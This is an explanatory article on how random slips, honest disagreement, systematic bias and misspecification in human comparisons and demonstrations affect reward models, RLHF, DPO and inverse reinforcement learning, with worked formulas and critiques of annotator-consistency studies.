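# How noise in human comparisons and demonstrations affects what AI systems learn

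## How AI systems learn from human choices and actions

Learning from human feedback is a group of machine-learning methods that teach a system an objective or a behaviour from what people choose or do. Engineers use these methods when nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, no program can reliably check whether a reply to a worried patient is good. The data are mainly comparisons and demonstrations. In a comparison, an annotator (a person paid or asked to judge outputs) picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. In a demonstration, a person called a demonstrator does the task, and the system learns from the recording.

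Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with tablets for high blood pressure, and an annotator must choose between two answers. Answer A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Answer B is longer and warmer, and assures the user that an ordinary painkiller is nothing to worry about. Some annotators will pick B. Now suppose a person steers a robot arm fifty times through the task of pushing a peg into a hole, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Some recordings will show the peg scraping along the rim before it goes in.

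Learning from comparisons took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to text. This approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the basic recipe in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on comparisons, then train the language model to score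 well on the reward model. In 2026 RLHF is one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and other AI models now supply some of the judgments that once came only from people.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to output y on prompt x. Annotators supply choices and no scores, so the method needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

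P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers about ibuprofen have equal scores, an annotator picks A half the time. If A scores one point higher, the annotator picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same constant to both answers' scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

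Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With y_w for the winner of a comparison and y_l for the loser, the loss on one comparison is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. Say A currently leads B by one point. A record in which A won contributes a loss of 0.31, and a record in which B won contributes 1.31, so each vote for B pulls the scores together. If 73% of a large group of annotators choose A, the average loss is lowest when A leads by about one point. Disagreement therefore has a use. The frequency of dissent is what tells the reward model how far apart two answers are.

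In practice, large groups of annotators rarely label the same pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several people, and for the rest the reward model had to generalise across similar pairs. Annotators may mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that teams commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

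### From a score to behaviour

The reward model then becomes the training objective for the language model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training produces output y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for the model before this stage began. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the model's outputs. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become less alike. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β allows stronger optimization. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the main reason for the penalty is that the reward model learned from outputs of a particular kind, and its scores are unreliable for outputs very different from those. Some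 researchers cap the divergence instead of penalizing it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the cap as their measure of optimization effort.

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The solution, π*, multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for any prompt x is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and equals zero when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

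Dividing by a small β greatly magnifies differences in score. Suppose that answers A and B start out equally likely and A scores one point higher. With β = 1, the trained model produces A 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. Ziegler and colleagues used values in this range, 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, with scores scaled so that one point was one standard deviation. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution because the model can learn only from outputs it happens to sample, but they push the model toward it.

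In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the solution to write the score in terms of the model's own probabilities. The score equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on the comparisons in one stage, with no separate reward model.

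### Learning from what people do

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. The recordings pair each situation s, such as a camera image and the position of the arm, with the action a that the demonstrator took, and training lowers −log π(a|s) for every pair. The robot learns to predict the person's next movement and then makes that movement itself. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to chatbots. For example, a doctor writes a good answer to the ibuprofen question, and the model learns to predict it piece by piece.

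A system that copies people faithfully will also copy their mistakes, as often as people make them. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Robots also face compounding error, in which one bad movement leads to a position that no recorded demonstration covers, and the next movement is worse.

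Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the demonstrator's goal, in the form of a reward function that would make their behaviour sensible. An engineer can then train a robot to pursue that reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea back to work on inverse optimal control in 1964. A goal can still apply when conditions change. If someone moves the hole or fits a heavier arm, the old movements may fail, but the robot can still aim to get the peg in without scraping the rim. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives this as the reason for inferring a reward instead of cloning the person.

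To get from behaviour to goal, the method needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. Perfection would be the wrong one, because a single scrape along the rim would then count as proof that the demonstrator wanted to scrape it. The standard choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which people take better actions with exponentially higher probability. With ξ for a whole course of movements,

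P(ξ) ∝ exp(α · r(ξ))

where α expresses how reliable the person is. At α = 0 the person acts at random, and as α grows the person comes ever closer to always doing the best thing. (Many papers write β for this number, though it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The learner searches for the reward function under which the recorded movements are most probable.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe comparisons and demonstrations as noisily rational choices from different sets of options. An annotator chooses between the two outputs on the screen, while a demonstrator implicitly chooses among all the ways the arm could have moved. With two options and α = 1, the formula for noisy rationality becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

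### What "noise" can mean

The word noise covers several quite different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some errors are accidental, such as when an annotator means to click A but clicks B, or a demonstrator's hand twitches. These errors are random noise, meaning they are independent of each other and of what the person is judging. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, simulate this noise by swapping the winner and loser in each comparison with a fixed probability, called the flip rate. In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap between two answers widens, but a person is as likely to misclick on an easy pair as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however obvious the choice.

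People also disagree without anyone being wrong. A nurse may prefer an answer that sends the user to a pharmacist, while a user who has already been to the pharmacist finds it useless. Ziegler and colleagues observed that many of their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs were alike, so even careful people who understood the task the same way disagreed. For such pairs, a flip rate has no clear meaning until someone decides whose preference the system should learn. A dataset records these disagreements the same way it records slips, as individual choices.

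Systematic bias is error in the same direction across items or people. If annotators in a hurry tend to favour longer and more reassuring answers, those answers will win too often. Lambert lists several such biases, including preferences for length, for certain formatting, and for answers that flatter the reader or agree with the reader's existing beliefs. Demonstrations can be biased too. If the camera hides the right side of the hole in a peg-insertion task, everyone may bring the peg in from the left. Collecting ten times as much data averages out random slips but does not remove systematic bias, and it makes the system more confident in the biased result.

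Misspecification is a mismatch between how people choose and how the learning method assumes they choose. It depends on both the data and the method, so the same recordings can be harmless for one learner and misleading for another. If demonstrators always approach from the left because of the camera, a learner that knows about the camera can discount the habit. A learner that assumes they are noisily rational and choosing among all possible movements will infer that the left side is better. Jeon and colleagues warn that the assumed set of options can also be wrong. For example, the joystick may not have allowed a straight approach. Hong and colleagues add cases from psychology, such as people who give too little weight to later consequences or misunderstand how the machine responds. Honest disagreement can also cause misspecification, because a single score per answer cannot represent two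 groups who want different things.

### How to measure the damage

Noise can do harm at three points, and researchers do not always measure at the same one.

The earliest place to measure noise is in the data. The measure for comparisons is the flip rate, the share whose recorded winner is wrong, and for demonstrations it is the share of actions that were mistakes.

Error in the learned score is usually measured by accuracy, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define as the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still exaggerate some differences tenfold. Other measures compare two reward functions directly. The one in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) does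 not require a trained system and excludes differences that cannot affect behaviour.

The last measure is behaviour after optimization, meaning how good the chatbot's answers are or how often the robot gets the peg in. The robot's successes are easy to count, but the chatbot's answers are hard to score because nobody can observe the true reward. Researchers can ask people to judge the new outputs, but Ziegler and colleagues caution against using the same pool of annotators for training and testing, since a bias the annotators share will look like success. A common substitute is a simulation in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human. Aouad and colleagues use a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, train much smaller reward models on those labels, and score the final outputs with the gold model.

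These measures can diverge, as the exponential solution shows. Suppose an answer is so odd that the starting model gives it once in a million tries. No annotator has seen anything like it, and the reward model, misled by a few bad labels elsewhere, scores it two points above all the other answers, which are tied. With β = 1, optimization raises its probability to about seven in a million, and users are unlikely to notice. With the same labels and reward model but β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(20), or about 485 million, and in the exact solution the model gives this answer more than 99% of the time.

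The formula does not imply that such an answer is likely to exist. The same few bad labels, mixed with thousands of good ones, might instead leave every ranking unchanged. The question is when a small share of wrong labels or clumsy demonstrations averages out, and when it produces a much larger error in the learned score or much worse behaviour after optimization.

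## How consistent human judgments are

Researchers can check consistency by counting how often two annotators choose the same output, and how often one annotator makes the same choice twice. Both rates are usually well below 100%. Neither is an error rate, because the dataset does not contain the right answers needed to count wrong labels.

### Agreement between annotators

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts the agreement rates of earlier work at 60% to 75%. In its own study, three doctoral students, all native speakers of Chinese, judged 300 pairs of answers to Chinese prompts, choosing either answer or a tie. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. The answers came from a pool of 65 models with between 0.5 billion and 236 billion parameters, so some pairs probably differed widely in quality, which makes agreement easier.

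Six language models also judged these pairs. They agreed with each other 90% to 96% of the time, and two of the three students agreed with every model more often than with either of the other students. The models learned from similar text and may have picked up the same habits, including the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are better judges.

Agreement can be much higher when answers differ plainly in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The questions covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967, where 1 is perfect.

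The correlation between two people's scores can be roughly converted into how often they would make the same choice. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at ρ, two people will pick the same winner from a randomly drawn pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For ρ = 0.967, that is about 92%. These random pairs are easier to judge than the ones annotators see in RLHF. A random draw might pair a correct fact with a garbled paragraph, while RLHF annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, often from the same model.

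### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators err independently, each with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e²

If the agreement rate is a, solving for e gives e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, near the top of the older range, e is about 16%. At 80% agreement e is about 11%, and at 60% it is about 28%.

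This calculation treats all pairs as equally hard. Suppose instead that annotators always get 46% of the pairs right and guess at random on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but their average error rate is 27%. Depending on how difficulty varies across pairs, 73% agreement is consistent with any average error rate between 16% and 27%.

A bigger assumption is that annotators' errors are independent. If every annotator prefers the answer that wrongly reassures the user about ibuprofen, agreement is 100% and every label is wrong. Shared errors raise the agreement rate, so high agreement does not limit how many labels are wrong.

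People may also disagree because there is no right answer. Suppose 84% of people prefer the answer that sends the user to a pharmacist, 16% sincerely prefer the other one, and nobody makes a mistake. Two people drawn at random will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is again 73%. We therefore cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether people were careless or had different preferences.

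Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated error rates without a second annotator. They ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong given the rest of the data. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

These figures are hard to accept as flip rates. If 48% of the recorded winners in SHP were wrong, its labels would be barely better than coin tosses. The high figures more likely arise because Pan and colleagues' method looks at one answer at a time. That suits HelpSteer, whose annotators rated each answer separately, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won. If the method treats winners as good answers and losers as bad ones, a poor answer that beat a worse one looks mislabeled. The low figures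 are doubtful too, because a program that searches for labels out of line with the rest will miss any error that most annotators make.

### The same person asked twice

Asking annotators the same question twice helps to distinguish careless errors from differences in taste. Annotators who err at random should contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other, while annotators with settled tastes should give the same answer again.

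*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a small test of consistency. Each participant compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden.

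| First preference | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Differences in taste between people cannot explain these reversals, because each person judged answers to their own questions. The researchers had also screened the pairs for substantial differences, so the answers were not nearly identical.

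The scale also offered "about the same", so in some of the 24 mismatches the person may have moved to a tie rather than to the other side. The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error on 68% would be about 11 points either way, and the true margin is probably wider because only ten people made them. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the direction the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six. The researchers nevertheless found the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

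That reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people it had not learned from. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes this as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own choices, but the highest accuracy a model could reach may be above that rate. Someone who would choose A on 85% of occasions matches their own earlier choice only about 74% of the time, while a model that always predicts A is right 85% of the time. The limit is as low as 74% only if people are either certain of their choice or choosing at random in each comparison.

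It also doesn't make sense to subtract this 68% from the 77% to 80% that Jin and colleagues found between people, because the tasks were different. To learn how much disagreement comes from inconsistency, researchers would need to take both measurements on the same pairs.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined what annotators disagreed about. They obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the ratings of two answers serves as the preference. The prompts came mainly from real users.

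Zhang and colleagues called a pair of answers contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Agreement between annotators was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Carelessness alone could produce this much disagreement. If four annotators each err independently 12% of the time, they will not be unanimous on 40% of pairs. To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read the answers in 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

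| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
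| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or garbled content | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. In an example of an unclear task, a user asked the AI to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the AI described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command line and waited for input. The errors in the last row are mistakes in the answers that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others.

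Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences, not their mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. This is good evidence of how the two answers differed, but weaker evidence of the annotators' preferences. Someone who chose the shorter answer may always prefer brevity or may have been in a hurry that day, and one vote per person isn't enough to tell. Classifying the disagreements also required judgment, and the three researchers' chance-corrected agreement on the full set of causes was just under 0.6.

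### What reward models learn from contested pairs

In principle, a reward model learns from split votes that two answers deserve similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models with 8 billion parameters, first on the majority verdict for each pair and then on every individual vote, and applying them to pairs held out of training.

A reward model trained on majority verdicts from MultiPref gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.80 on contested pairs. When it was trained on individual votes instead, the figures were 0.67 and 0.66. The individual votes made the model less confident on both kinds of pair without teaching it which ones people disagree on, so it was underconfident where annotators agreed.

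Zhang and colleagues found that a small gap between a reward model's two scores did not help identify contested pairs, the ones annotators disagreed on. Their test was equivalent to drawing one contested pair and one agreed pair at random and checking which had the smaller gap. The contested pair did only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Two reward models from other groups did no better.

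Part of the trouble may be that reward models usually give each answer a single score, so Zhang and colleagues also trained some to predict an average and a spread. These models detected contested pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and they picked the winner as accurately as the single-score models did. Another version, which predicted the whole distribution of ratings, reached 65% on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

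Optimization makes the problem worse. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. With β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the exact solution produces the favoured answer about a million times as often as the other. Even a probability of 0.66 gives a ratio of about 760. A chatbot trained this way will almost always give one side's answer to a question that divided annotators.

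Replacing annotators with an AI judge does not remove the difficulty. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

People can differ in taste only if they have tastes to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have none, drawing on two ideas from the behavioural sciences.

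In 1964 Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and such answers are called non-attitudes. Paul Slovic's 1995 review covers a different idea, that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still carries some information about what the person cares about.

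Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in individual people's ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

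The PRISM figure does not measure how often people contradict themselves. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65. In more than half of the pairs, annotators gave different scores to different answers, as they are supposed to do. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as similar. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold applied to a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs gives a rate of 54.9%.

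The best evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which one person rated an identical answer from the same model twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. When a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one annotator rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like inattention, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. In the remaining case, the researchers saw a real but unsettled opinion.

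These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers looked for non-attitudes in content that gives nobody a reason to have a preference, such as greetings, so all 18 reversals on greetings and similar small talk were, as expected, classified as non-attitudes. The annotator who scored the greeting may instead have been confused about the scale or comparing the greeting with whatever came just before.

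The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16. An annotator who rates the first prompt 20 points more harmful is following the researchers' own standard but still adds to the 35.7%.

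The three pairs of prompts considered equivalent are a cleaner test of consistency. On these, 16.7% of the 281 repeated judgments differed by more than 30 points, and another 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points. Both prompts in one pair asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, but in different technical language, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. The average ratings for this pair were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's ratings overall. The averages for each of the other two pairs were almost the same, so individual annotators' changes largely cancelled out. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more common.

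Both datasets contain ratings, while most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater whose standard for a score of 70 drifts over an afternoon may still choose consistently between two answers shown side by side.

### Whether inconsistent annotators lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues also make a more worrying claim, that inconsistent annotators err in a particular direction. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

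inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

An inconsistency value near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The less inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the more inconsistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If these annotators are both unreliable and lenient, their errors are systematically biased and will not average out.

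The formula measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, not across repeats of the same question. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm at 100 each, while another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 as the prompts become more dangerous. The formula gives the first annotator an inconsistency of zero and the second a much higher one, though the second may be the more careful judge.

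People who rate most harmful prompts near 100 have little room to vary within a theme, so they look consistent. This could account for part of the link between strictness and consistency. Dividing by each person's own baseline only partly corrects for this, because their low ratings for harmless prompts keep the baseline high.

Even if the stricter annotators were truly consistent, that would not make them right. Tiwari had two language models score each GPT-2 answer three times. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 97% of the answers the same score all three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score.

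The 18.6% is also less certain than it appears. Ghafouri and colleagues obtained their verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking the majority, counting a rating above 50 as a vote for harmful. In their appendix, the verdicts on 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did, but the appendix does not derive 18.6% from either number. Some verdicts close to the cut-off would change whichever half was removed, so a fair test would compare the result with removing a random half. The appendix does not include that comparison.

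Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they describe the effect on training as an open question. Filtering could even harm training, because it discards half of the data. If the formula penalises people who distinguish mild requests from dangerous ones, the remaining ratings will also contain less of the information a reward model needs to tell such requests apart.

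## What mathematics says about noisy comparisons

A short calculation shows that purely random errors slow learning but mostly leave the ranking of answers intact. Small errors can do more harm when a preference is nearly unanimous, when only one person has judged a pair, or when annotators want different things for reasons nobody recorded.

### Random flips

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and a slip reverses the record with probability ε, the flip rate. A appears as the winner if the annotator preferred A and no slip occurred, or preferred B and slipped. The probability of a recorded win for A is therefore

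q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model the score gap is log(p / (1 − p)), so the gap that a reward model learns shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. A still leads. Subtracting one half from each side shows why:

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Flips shrink A's lead in the vote, but they cannot reverse it while fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

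A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. When a pair is close, A's share of n votes has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). For the lead to be twice the standard error, n must be at least 1 / ((1 − 2ε)²(p − 1/2)²), so the number of votes needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Score gap learned when p = 0.9 | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels | Comparisons needed when p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
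| 0% | 2.20 | 1 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.6 | 625 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.8 | 1,100 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6 | 2,500 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 45% | 0.16 | 100 | 40,000 |

The number of comparisons needed rises slowly at first and then steeply as the flip rate increases. Strong preferences require far fewer comparisons. With p = 0.9, about 150 are enough even at a 40% flip rate. The comparisons don't all have to be between the same two answers, because a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs. The calculation does not apply to systematic errors, which optimization can amplify.

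Flips also distort the scores, because they shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. At a 20% flip rate, a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.30 and a gap of 5 becomes 1.36. This can reverse the order of two answers that annotators never compare directly. Suppose the true scores of four answers are 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for D and 0 for C, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The estimated gap between A and C is 1.36. The gaps between B and D and between D and C are each estimated at 0.99, which places B 1.97 above C and therefore above A. More comparisons of these pairs will not correct the error.

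Real datasets usually contain only two answers per prompt, so a reward model has to connect pairs through features they share. If garbled answers lose by wide margins and long-winded ones lose by narrow margins, random label flips should make the reward model penalize garbling too little relative to length.

A learner that knows the flip rate can undo the distortion. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers 10% of the time does this for a flip rate of 5%, since a random answer is right half the time. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss instead. If L is the usual loss on a record and L′ is the loss with winner and loser swapped, they use

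[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

A record is correct with probability 1 − ε, in which case it contributes this amount. If it is flipped, it contributes the same expression with L and L′ exchanged. The L′ terms cancel in the average, leaving exactly the loss on clean data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of adjustable parameters. n must therefore grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)² to keep that bound constant, the same factor as in the table.

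### Near-certain preferences

In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over B equals A's lead over C plus C's lead over B. Adding score gaps means multiplying odds, so two probabilities determine the third:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + (1 − P(A over C))(1 − P(C over B)) / (P(A over C) · P(C over B)))

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this formula is very sensitive when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose that A beats C 99% of the time, C beats B 2% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The odds are 99 and 1/49, their product is about 2, and the implied probability that A beats B is 67%. If the trained model estimates the first probability as 98.01% instead of 99%, the product is about 1 and the implied probability is 50%. If it estimates 99.99%, the implied probability is 99.5%. Changing one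 preference by about two percentage points can therefore change another by nearly fifty.

Both A and B almost always beat C, so the preference between them depends on the difference between two large score gaps. Near certainty, a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in the gap. A probability of 0.9801 corresponds to a gap of 3.9, and 0.9999 to a gap of 9.2. The change has little effect on the training loss. If the true probability is 0.99, predicting 0.9801 raises the average loss on the A-C comparisons by 0.003, and predicting 0.9999 raises it by 0.036.

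Even a low flip rate can greatly change the implied preference. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.02. If 1% of the labels are flipped, the observed probabilities become about 0.990 and 0.030, and the implied probability of preferring A to B falls from 0.995 to 0.75.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for this effect in language models by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the preference for one pair of animals at 99%, varied the second pair in steps of five percentage points, and left the third pair out of the data. The trained model's preference on the missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. When they set the first pair to 50% instead, the preference on the missing pair changed much more gradually. Some jumps occurred where the formula does not predict them, and Xu and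 Kankanhalli think biases in the language model or difficulties in optimization may be the cause.

They also produced a reversal in a real 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia. The prompt asked for a poison that would make someone ill. According to the model, a short reply that only asked why the user wanted to know had a 95% chance of beating a brief harmful answer. After the researchers added a sentence in which the assistant hesitates to tell, the chance fell to 44%. Against a longer harmful answer, the same edit lowered the chance only from 99.9% to 98.2%. The researchers wrote the replies to produce this result, so the example shows that such reversals exist but not that they are common.

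A small error grows greatly only when A and B both nearly always beat C, or both nearly always lose to it. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that a small error in the first would more than double in 7% of cases and grow more than tenfold in 0.3%. Reward models produce extreme probabilities more often than an even spread would, but how often varies greatly between models. On 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF, the Nvidia model gave the recorded winner a probability of at least 0.99 in 1,795 pairs (21%), while a smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 167 (2%).

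The Nvidia model also gave the recorded winner less than a 5% chance in 1,184 pairs, so at least a quarter of its most confident predictions, those above 95% for either answer, contradicted the label. If its probabilities were accurate, fewer than one in twenty would have. Much of the certainty therefore comes from the scale of the model's scores, and these counts do not show that people are nearly unanimous on a fifth of pairs. People should be nearly unanimous more often when an answer contains a plain factual error or dangerous instructions than when two competent answers differ in style.

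### Pairs that one person has judged

If 80% of people prefer A to B but only one person labels the pair, the data will show 100% support for the winner, and the winner will be B one time in five. With three labels, the vote is still unanimous 52% of the time.

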